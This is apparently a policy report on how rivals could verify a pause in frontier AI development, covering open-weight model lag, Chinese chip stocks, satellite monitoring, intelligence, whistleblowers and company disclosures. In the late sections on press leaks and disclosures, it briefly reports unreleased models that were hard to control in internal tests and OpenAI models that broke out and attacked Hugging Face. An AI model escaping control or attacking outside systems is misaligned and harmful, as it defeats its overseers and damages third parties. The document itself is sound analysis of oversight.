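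A week after the launch, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of joint hacking tests. The longest test is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, the models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

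These results do not necessarily contradict the general scores. Earlier that July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI had noted that two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest gains in hacking ability it had ever observed. A developer only slightly more than three months behind would not yet have matched those gains. K3's lag in months may therefore have been ordinary, even though the gap in ability was unusually large.

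The averages also omit how often each model completed the whole network attack, which a rival would want to know. K3 did so in one of its ten attempts, and the two best American models did so in six and seven of theirs. K3 was therefore well short of a trigger based on reliable hacking, but it had met one based on whether a model could carry out such an attack at all. The simulated network had no defenders, so even the complete run shows only that K3 could attack small and poorly protected systems.

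AISI and CAISI called their findings preliminary. K3's overall hacking score is based only on the 41 browser flaws, so its margin of error is wider than the other models'. K3's hosting limited which tests AISI and CAISI could run, and Moonshot had not yet published the weights.

AISI's own study found that open-weight models lagged closed ones in hacking by less than it had measured before. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short hacking tasks and seven months earlier on the simulated network. For most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. AISI trusts the short tasks more, because it has 70 of them and only a few networks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

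The effort testers make can affect scores a good deal. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics problems using a prompt that Z.ai recommended, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without the prompt. A tester who doesn't know a rival's model well will tend to underestimate it, which leads to a miss during a pause.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests another reason for K3's uneven results. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, which means training on its answers. The public versions of American models block many hacking requests, so a company that copied their answers might gain general ability but relatively little skill at hacking. That would explain K3's scores, but they could also mean that Moonshot hadn't worked much on hacking yet. The reason matters for a forecast because if Moonshot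 depends on copying, it would probably slow down once American companies stopped releasing better models, and it could hardly overtake them that way.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Three months later, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. Its predecessor had scored 33 percent.

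An analyst who relied on the July tests would have been badly out of date by the end of October. The released model's score of 81 percent also partly reflects a decision about what to publish. It fairly measures what an outsider can do with the downloaded model, but Moonshot evidently knows how to build one that scores 90.5 percent. If a trigger were set at 85 percent, the released model would fall below it even though the company could build one that exceeds it.

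Moonshot announced what it had done and gave a good reason for it. A developer that wanted to avoid a trigger could do the same without announcing it. Birch could remove the relevant material from every model it released, keep the full version for its own researchers, and pass each of Alder's tests.

K3.1 Pro came closer to the frontier in general ability than any earlier open-weight model. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on launch day, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58. Three other leading American models, including GPT-6 Astra, had 53.

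A country's newspapers could fairly report that as second place in the world. Measured in time, the same model is 52, 64 or 93 days behind, depending on the end date used. Raschka counts the lag from 1 September, when Claude Fable 5.1 reached K3.1 Pro's score. Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro 52 days later, on 23 October, and published the weights on 4 November, which gives Raschka's figure of 64 days at release. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. On this measure, a developer's lag grows by a day for each day it releases nothing, however fast it is working.

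The latest general estimate of the lag is 93 days, but the latest for hacking is longer. On 16 October, a week before K3.1 Pro came out, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the leading open-weight model. That is close to the upper end of what AISI found for hacking in July. K3.1 Pro may have shortened the lag since.

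### What a release leaves out

All these figures depend on what developers choose to release. Testing adds little delay. CAISI published its results for V4 Pro a week after the launch and those for GLM-5.2 after about three weeks. The longer delay is between training a model and releasing it, and outsiders rarely learn how long that was. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the scores on Artificial Analysis's index earlier with private models. Epoch AI cautions that the leading closed laboratories don't always release their best work, and reports of much stronger unreleased models at American companies support this.

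Unreleased models can distort the estimated lag in either direction. Alder's real lead over Birch is longer than a comparison of released models would show if Alder keeps its best model private, and shorter if Birch does. For a trigger set at a fixed level of ability, only Birch's unreleased models matter, and they can only make the estimate of Birch's ability too low.

A released model that passes the trigger in a sound test is nearly conclusive evidence that its developer has reached that level of capability. A model that falls short is much weaker evidence that the developer hasn't. Developers can't withdraw open weights, so testers can return to a model months later with better prompts and tools and raise their estimate.

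Open weights also let testers keep their questions secret. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on its own servers and never used the companies' online services. If Z.ai or DeepSeek stopped publishing weights, CAISI would have to send its private questions to a Chinese company, which could read them and might recognize the tester. Beijing's testers already face this problem with the leading American models.

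Releases provide even less evidence about whether a rival has stopped. If Birch released a stronger model four months into a pause, Alder could measure the model's capability within weeks, but it would still have to find out whether Birch had trained the model before the pause began.

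## Estimating computing power from chip imports, production and data centers

A developer can keep a model private, but it needs chips to train one. Analysts who know roughly how many AI chips a country has can estimate how large a model its developers could train, whatever they choose to release. Most public work of this kind concerns China, and it is a form of bookkeeping:

chips available = last year's stock − retirements + legal imports + smuggled chips + domestic production + capacity rented abroad

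Chips inside the country accumulate from year to year. Rented capacity does not, so an analyst should count only what developers can rent now.

To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100, which the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The conversion ignores memory, which also matters a good deal to a chip's performance. Nvidia's H20, designed to comply with US export rules, counts as 0.15 of an H100, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from April 2026, rates it as arguably better than an H100 at running models for customers.

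### Legal imports

Legal imports are the best-documented part of the total, because Nvidia and its competitor AMD publish their sales. ChinaTalk estimates that China had legally bought about 460,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 395,000 to 570,000. Nearly half of that came from 1.5 million H20s.

Export licenses are a much worse guide to chip imports than sales. By August 2026 Washington had approved up to 100,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips for each Chinese buyer, but ByteDance and Tencent had received only about 10,000 each, according to 凤凰网's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the following quarter and then stopped shipping them (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026). If each chip cost $25,000 to $30,000, Nvidia sold between 80,000 and 96,000 of them. The Council on Foreign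 Relations had considered what would happen if China received three million H200s in 2026, which would have exceeded anything China could produce itself until 2028 at the earliest. Falling imports are poor evidence of a pause, since trade policy can stop shipments while developers keep training with the chips they have.

Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power differ partly because some include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production records to put the share at about 10 percent since 2022. ChinaTalk's figures imply 14 percent with rented chips and about 9 percent without them.

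### Smuggled chips

Smuggling leaves few public records unless somebody gets caught or talks to a reporter. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists court cases and press investigations that involve about 282,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Two cases account for almost nine tenths of that total. US prosecutors allege that employees of Supermicro, a server maker, diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its data centers. The other 50,000 may not all have gone to China.

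Epoch AI then has to guess what share of smuggling is detected. It assumes between 10 and 80 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If every allegation were true, the known cases would imply a total of about 350,000 at 80 percent detection and 2.8 million at 10 percent. After discounting doubtful allegations, Epoch AI gets a median estimate of 530,000.

It also makes a separate estimate based on sales in China's gray market. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. This method gives a median of 700,000 chips through 2025. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

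ChinaTalk's median is lower, at 452,000, mainly because it assumes that smugglers moved fewer of Nvidia's newest chips, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. The two estimates are fairly close, but this is only weak confirmation because both draw on the work of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) argues that smuggling has seriously undermined US export controls. News can also shift both estimates. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public.

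Trade statistics are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with smuggling. A surge in trade is harder to interpret. Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia were 366 percent higher in March 2025 than a year earlier, and Tom's Hardware noted that Malaysia could have been building data centers or passing chips on to China.

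Investigators probably detect only part of the chip smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, examined six months of government records and concluded that its count was almost certainly too low. Smuggling routes also change. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes relabeled goods and transit through Southeast Asia, and reports that Washington will require licenses for many advanced-chip shipments to five countries. The licenses will create new records for analysts, but also give smugglers a reason to route shipments through other countries.

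### Domestic production

Huawei makes most of China's own AI chips, under the name Ascend. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 of them in 2025, and The Decoder reports a nearly identical projection from the research firm SemiAnalysis. For 2026, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, or less than 4 percent of the computing power it expects Nvidia to ship.

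Other estimates for 2026 are far lower. The Hudson Institute cites Institute for Progress figures that put Huawei's output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s. By Epoch AI's measurements, a B300 is equivalent to about 3.4 H100s, so the range is roughly 210,000 to 540,000 H100-equivalents. Memory may explain part of the gap. AI chips usually need high-bandwidth memory, which China struggles to make, but half of the Ascends in Epoch AI's estimate use a slower kind that Chinese factories produce in quantity. An analyst who counted only chips with high-bandwidth memory would get a much smaller total.

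Factory capacity is a poor substitute for estimates of actual output. SemiAnalysis calculates that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, could make tens of millions of dies a year for Huawei's Ascend chips if it devoted all its advanced production to them. (A die is the piece of silicon that does the computing.) But Epoch AI expects China to produce enough high-bandwidth memory for only about 240,000 Ascends in 2026, and it expects Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory to run out during the year. An analyst who treated SMIC's capacity as Huawei's output would overstate that output several times over. American analysts made a similar mistake in the 1950s when they treated Soviet production capacity as actual production.

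Analysts can also easily confuse dies with chips. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025) reported that Huawei planned up to 1.6 million dies for 2026, including those for 600,000 of its 910C chips. Each 910C contains two dies, so the 910Cs alone would have used 1.2 million, and the whole plan would have produced about a million chips at most.

### Rented capacity and retirements

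ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents in other countries, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Much of this is in Southeast Asia, and renting it is generally legal. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud providers how much of their computing power serves companies based in China, and none would give a figure.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers could use these chips for large training runs, because data takes too long to travel between the data center and China. That doubt seems overstated, since the distance hardly matters if all the training chips are in one place and someone can carry the data there. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build models on Nvidia chips, and planned to take the models home.

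Chip retirements are the least documented part of the sum. Chips burn out or become too inefficient to run, but ChinaTalk does not subtract them. The total below assumes that 5 percent of the stock inside China is retired each year.

### A total for the end of 2026

These figures give a rough total for China, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in China at the end of 2025 | 1.25 | 2.02 | 3.27 |
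| Retirements in 2026 | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.16 |
| Legal imports in 2026 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Smuggled chips in 2026 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 1.29 |
| Domestic production in 2026 | 0.21 | 0.88 | 1.40 |
| Capacity rented abroad | 0.60 | 1.03 | 1.80 |
| **Total** | **2.3** | **4.4** | **7.7** |

The opening stock combines ChinaTalk's estimates of legal imports and domestic production with Epoch AI's newer estimate of smuggling. For 2026, the table repeats Epoch AI's 2025 smuggling figures, which may be too high now that prosecutors have disrupted several big operations. The low figure for domestic production comes from the Institute for Progress. The high figure is 6 percent of Nvidia's expected output, which is the most Epoch AI considers plausible for Huawei and leaves some room for smaller Chinese chipmakers.

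The range from 2.3 to 7.7 million is too wide, because it is correct only if every estimate is wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the usual method is to take the distance from each middle figure to its low one, square the distances, add them up and take the square root, then do the same for the high figures. The smuggling errors are an exception, since anyone who underestimated smuggling in 2025 has probably underestimated it in 2026 too. Adding the smuggling errors for the two years together before squaring gives a range of roughly 3.3 to 6.4 million.

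Smuggling contributes most to that range. Domestic production and rented capacity each add about 1.2 million to the gap between the low and high totals, while legal imports add only 50,000. Doubling the retirement rate would lower the middle total by about 100,000. An agency with money for one more investigation should therefore spend it on smuggling or foreign cloud contracts rather than on Nvidia's accounts.

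Attempts to check such totals have had mixed results. In a companion article for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino estimated that China's AI industry would need 2.8 million H100-equivalents of computing power for its work, the same as ChinaTalk's count of chips through 2025. Corvino calls this method the less precise of the two, and the match may be a coincidence. ChinaTalk's count would have been just over 3 million if it had used Epoch AI's smuggling estimate.

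Figures released at a Chinese industry conference are lower. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, reports national capacity equal to about 800,000 H100s in June 2025, less than half of what ChinaTalk estimates was in the country by the end of that year. Growth between the two dates explains some of the difference, and anyone releasing a count in China has an obvious reason to leave out smuggled chips.

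### From a stock to a training run

To estimate what a group of chips could train, an analyst multiplies the number of chips by the operations each can do per second, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If 100,000 of them run for 90 days at 40 percent of full speed, they complete:

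100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

That is about 30 times the figure Wasil and colleagues give for the most powerful models of 2024. It is also well above 10²⁶ operations, and Anthropic's chief architect says most of the company's 2026 models stayed below that level. A secret run of this size would therefore seriously violate a pause.

Because the inputs are multiplied together, the same percentage error in any of them has the same effect. At 20 percent of full speed, the run would reach only 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. That could easily happen on Chinese chips, whose software is much less mature than Nvidia's. Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but returned to Nvidia after failing to complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers. A developer with fewer chips could compensate by training for longer. With only 20,000 H100s,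 it could do the whole calculation in 450 days, if the pause lasted that long.

An analyst can learn little about a secret run from a national chip total. The run in this calculation needs 100,000 chips, which is about 2 percent of the middle estimate for China and 4 percent of the lowest. No plausible correction to the total would show that China lacked the chips. To rule out the run under the middle estimate, an analyst would have to know how China was using about 98 percent of its chips.

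A country's total stock of chips overstates what one developer could gather, because many companies own the chips and some, such as H20s, are better suited to serving customers than to training models. Ownership records do not show who could use the chips either. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* notes that most leading developers train on chips that belong to someone else.

### Counting chips from above

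Satellite images can help analysts judge whether particular data center buildings are running, as at Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) treats a building as in use when construction has finished and its cooling fans show colored smears, which appear when the fans are spinning because the satellite records different colors a moment apart. It also uses parked cars as evidence. In March 2026 one building had water vapor above its cooling towers, while another had none and still had a crane over it, so Epoch AI concluded that the second was not yet fully running. By mid-August three buildings were fully running.

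Epoch AI estimates that the three buildings supply 170 megawatts to their computers and hold 81,000 H100-equivalents, based on the cooling equipment, company disclosures and what it knows about Huawei's chips. On the same assumptions as before, the chips could complete about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

That estimate depends heavily on information that satellite images don't show. Epoch AI relies on a report that about 76 percent of the area's server racks are occupied. If the true figure were 40 percent, the same buildings would hold only about 43,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also used a local government announcement to estimate when a fourth building would open. A government hiding a violation would probably stop making such announcements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using images and documents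 together, because neither is enough alone.

Smaller sites are much harder to spot. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that a developer could split a large run among sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each, so 20 sites would hold the 100,000 chips in the example. At Horinger's ratio of power to computing, each site would draw only about 10 megawatts, which an ordinary commercial data center or factory might also use. If the developer rented racks in a shared building, satellite images might show no change. How reassuring it is to find no secret site therefore depends on how likely the search was to detect one.

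Lists of known data centers omit an unknown number of others. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the available data on Chinese computing systems as a lower bound because the data include only verified systems.

### Following chips instead of finding buildings

Wasil and colleagues consider national technical means a valuable starting point that could plausibly reveal large AI facilities. Besides using satellites and power monitoring, they would search customs records for surges in chip shipments that a region's declared data centers could not explain, and have banks report unusual purchases of AI hardware. A violator could avoid customs records by making its own chips or using old ones, and avoid bank reports by buying through shell companies. Wasil and colleagues hope that several imperfect methods together would catch what any one of them misses, though they concede that computing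 spread over many small sites could still go undetected.

Scher and Thiergart are more skeptical of searching for buildings. They would concentrate on tracking chips, partly because hidden data centers are hard to find and partly because distributed training can spread the work across many sites, none of which need look suspicious. Chips are also closer to what an agreement would restrict, and their narrow supply chain has few places to watch. Inspectors would count the chips at known sites and install cameras to check that none left. Alternatively, they could estimate each chip's location from how quickly it responded to signals from servers around the world, provided that nobody had extracted the secret key that identified it.

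Tracking chips is probably the better approach, but it needs an accurate starting count, and cameras and inspections need the rival's consent. It would work best for chips that Nvidia has yet to sell. About two million H100-equivalents were already in China by the end of 2025, on the middle estimate, and perhaps a third of them were smuggled in. Huawei's production is also harder for Washington to follow than Nvidia's. For now, high-bandwidth memory is scarce, so an agency that knew how much Huawei had could estimate the maximum number of its most capable chips the company could make. That will become less useful as Chinese memory factories expand.

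### What the chips are doing

Even a perfect chip inventory, like a perfect electricity reading, would not show what the chips are computing. Epoch AI notes that developers may use one data center for experiments, training and serving customers. A developer could therefore stop or restart training without changing the number of chips it has. A chip count is better suited to checking limits on the chips themselves, such as an agreement to stop building data centers.

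Better algorithms gradually make any such limit less effective. Suppose that each year researchers halve the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability. Two years into a pause, the 100,000 chips in the example could train a model that would have taken 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations at the start, and an analyst who tracked every chip would not have detected the gain.

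## What espionage, insiders and leaks can add

A developer's employees would know about a better training method even if no chips had moved. They also know whether the company has a stronger unreleased model, whether a training run is under way, and whether management ordered a stop and people obeyed. Outsiders can hardly determine these things from images and inventories. Few employees know all of this, however. A technician may see thousands of chips training a model without knowing how good the result is, and the director who signed the order to stop may be wrong about whether every team followed it.

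*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, three of which depend on people instead of hardware: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These three need no new technology, so governments could start using them soonest, but Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear. Intelligence is the only one of the three that a government might be able to use without the rival's agreement, though other countries would then find it hard to check the findings.

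### Human sources and intercepted communications

A human source with good access can report what management ordered, which sites the order covered and whether anyone plans to restart. Plans are especially hard to learn about any other way because they leave almost no physical trace. During the Cold War, Western agencies valued Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who reported on his country's missiles, for this kind of access.

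Sources may exaggerate to stay useful, pass on office gossip as something they saw, or secretly work for the other side. During a pause, an honest source could be just as misleading. A researcher at Birch whose project has stopped might report that the whole company has stopped, while another team keeps training models in a building the researcher has never entered.

An analyst would start by asking how the source knows, and whether somebody in that job could know. The analyst would then look for a consequence of the claim that could be observed another way. If a source reports that a training run began at a certain site in May, the cooling fans there should have been running since May. Idle fans would come close to disproving the claim, but running fans wouldn't prove it, since the chips might be in use for customers instead. A second source adds little if both heard the story from the same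 colleague.

Intercepted communications can establish the date and wording of an order, and people who don't suspect surveillance have no reason to stage their conversations. But they use nicknames, boast, and discuss plans they never carry out. A message about restarting "the big one" on Monday could refer to a training run, a service for customers or a broken storage system. Analysts need technical help to tell these apart, and they can compare the message with what happens on Monday. If the messages stop, the project may have ended, or the agency may have lost its access.

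### The DeepSeek surprise of January 2025

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that it said beat OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, and The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* infers that the intelligence agencies had not warned them. That inference is likely correct, but the agencies' reports remain secret, and officials don't read everything they receive. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot by the fall of 2024.

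Officials had a good forecast of when a competitor would catch up with OpenAI. Before releasing its first reasoning model, the company told members of the National Security Council and the Energy Department that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors, according to The Washington Times (2025). DeepSeek caught up about five months later. But Katrina Mulligan, who works on OpenAI's ties with military and intelligence officials, said the company had not expected the first laboratory to catch up to be Chinese. Officials could similarly misjudge which rival to watch during a pause, monitoring Birch closely while a developer that nobody had asked to join passed the trigger.

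Information about DeepSeek had been public for some time. The Cipher Brief points to admiring profiles in the Chinese press from 2023, a 1,950-square-meter office, and a subsidy program in its home city, Hangzhou, that reimbursed AI developers for up to $34 million a year of computing. SemiAnalysis had also written about the company several times. The Cipher Brief concedes that the signs it lists look clearer in hindsight, since many start-ups have flattering press and a big office. SemiAnalysis's work was probably the best clue, but few people seem to have seen it. From the New World's *How DC Missed DeepSeek* reports that its author never heard the company mentioned in Washington in 2024.

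Even after the release, the government had little analysis of its own. Tim Fist, a technology policy researcher, complained in congressional testimony that the initial American reaction relied entirely on DeepSeek's account of what its models could do. He wanted a dedicated team to predict the capabilities of unreleased models from research papers, code and other indirect signs, combined with secret intelligence and information from American developers.

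Agencies have neglected public information before. Fortune (2023) reported that Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee reviewed classified reports from the first weeks of the Covid-19 outbreak and found that the most useful early warnings came from public reporting, diplomatic cables and medical experts. This suggests that agencies should read more widely, but neither this case nor DeepSeek's is much evidence of whether they could catch a violator. DeepSeek wanted attention and published its work, which a developer secretly breaking a pause would not do.

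IFP's August 2026 recommendations address some of these weaknesses. IFP wants a single organization for Chinese technology that would bring together specialists in human sources, intercepts and counterintelligence. Analysts across the agencies would see all the raw material those specialists collect. The agencies would also hire private AI experts to help interpret what they collect. Such experts might have recognized DeepSeek's importance sooner. Currently, according to The Cipher Brief, intelligence officers must clear burdensome reviews before they can approach American companies. Giving more people access to raw reports would increase the risk that someone exposes a source.

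IFP recommends that the agencies help American AI companies defend themselves by detecting foreign spies and misleading them. Misleading spies makes sense in a race but would cause trouble during a pause. If American developers had really stopped, false information spread with Washington's help could convince Beijing that they hadn't.

### Whistleblowers

Whistleblowers come forward by choice and may have documents that show exactly what a company did. But an employee might mistake a permitted safety experiment for forbidden training, or give a distorted account because of a grudge. An inspector could check the claim against records of what the company's chips were running, or interview someone from another team who should have noticed the same activity.

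The chance that someone reports a hidden training run depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each of them has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87 percent. With 50 people it is 39 percent, and with ten it is 10 percent. The real chances would probably be lower, because a violator would choose loyal people and frighten the rest. The chances may also fall over time, since a developer whose AI systems do most of the research needs to tell fewer people.

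Public warnings from insiders are more common than specific accusations. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed with him. Their statements are good evidence of what some Anthropic researchers fear, but an analyst checking a pause would need a project's name, its start date and the data center where it ran.

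American law might not protect someone who supplied those details. California's SB-53 covers employees who reasonably believe that their company's activities create a catastrophic danger or break the law, and IFP notes that a federal bill from 2025 would cover reports of security vulnerabilities and threats to public safety, public health or national security. Breaking a voluntary promise to pause might not meet any of these conditions. Federal trade-secret law has a similar gap. It protects employees who disclose a secret to the government in confidence, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Legislators could close these gaps by making the pause a legal duty.

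A Chinese employee who told American inspectors about a secret training run would be in far more danger, because Beijing could treat the disclosure as espionage. Baker and colleagues propose narrow, non-public whistleblower programs and consider how to protect participants from a state that wants to silence them. Even a well-designed program would have to persuade employees that the protection would work, and they could lose a great deal if it didn't.

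### Press leaks and company disclosures

On 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates had spoken to Axios. They described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and a dispute over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use or stop training new ones.

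The article is strong evidence that such models exist, but a trigger needs a score, and "far more powerful" is not one. The two dozen people also can't be counted as two dozen independent observations, because many of them may have heard the same discussions. Some think the companies should stop training new models, which gives them a reason to emphasize how powerful and dangerous the models are. The companies have the opposite incentive, to reassure the public, yet neither reply that Mills quotes disputes the central claim. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

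Other evidence supports the leak. As Mills notes, an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Anyone with the training can check the proof without trusting the company, and it sets a lower bound on what the mathematician and the model could do together. Within two weeks Anthropic had also published its chart with three unreleased models.

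Companies sometimes disclose unreleased models well before reporters find out about them. In August, Anthropic described "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and which it did not plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never means to offer. A competitor that read the disclosure would have learned that a stronger model existed and was already helping with research. Those facts are among the hardest to establish from outside.

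An accurate disclosure can also leave the wrong impression. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a confidential version gave a central estimate just under two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR, which had read both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. If a pause had a trigger at twofold acceleration, a rival relying on the public report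 would have thought Anthropic was safely below it.

Voluntary disclosure also lets the company decide what to reveal. IFP points out that neither California's SB-53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose that its models had broken out and attacked Hugging Face.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR much more access than a rival could expect. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

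METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Different choices in the analysis give multiples from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other developers' models gives 1.4.

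A rival would have struggled to detect the acceleration from outside. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, and guesses that AI's contribution to the research accounts for about 80 percent of it. Counting Anthropic's chips would therefore not have revealed it. Released models weren't a much better guide. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Data on the unreleased models make that hard to believe.

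Readers still have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other developers. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. Publishing it might not have settled the question, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations and left even Anthropic's own researchers uncertain.

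The assessment would have been a more useful model for verifying a pause if METR had checked how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR had planned this check, which is close to the audit that Larsen and Dean propose, but Anthropic dropped it midway through the assessment. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR lacked unrestricted access to the company's internal systems and unreleased models. METR was also working by invitation, and it acknowledges that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Inspectors in a pause would need rights that the developer couldn't withdraw during an inspection.

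They would also have to report more quickly. METR published a week after its 11-week stay ended. That is fast for a study of long-term trends, but a developer could have started and finished a six-week training run during the stay.

### What companies may learn about each other

A company can lawfully learn a good deal about its competitors by reading their papers and job advertisements, listening to customers who have tried both products, and noticing which researchers have left. A burst of hiring for data center engineers might suggest an expansion, but the advertisements could be months old or mostly meant to impress investors. Commercial researchers can learn more. In June 2025, according to The Washington Times, Strider, a company that sells intelligence to businesses, and the Special Competitive Studies Project published the addresses, operating status and capacity of 207 Chinese AI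 data centers.

Companies that sell access to their models have another source in their records of how customers use them. These records are central to accusations that Chinese developers distilled American models. In early 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said DeepSeek might have distilled OpenAI's models, according to The Cipher Brief's *China's DeepSeek Breakthrough and What It Means for National Security*. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked* went further and said DeepSeek's model appeared to have been built with stolen American technology.

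Anthropic gave a more detailed account in February 2026. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said it had traced the accounts through network addresses and details of the requests, in some cases with help from other companies. It also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

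Such records can show who was probably asking and what they asked, but not what they did with the answers. A developer might send many questions to compare Claude with its own model, and traffic from a reseller can come from many unrelated customers. Questions that systematically cover one skill after another are stronger evidence of training. The best confirmation would be the rival's training data, which Anthropic can't see. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused and favors tighter export controls on China, so an independent expert should examine the records before a government relies on them.

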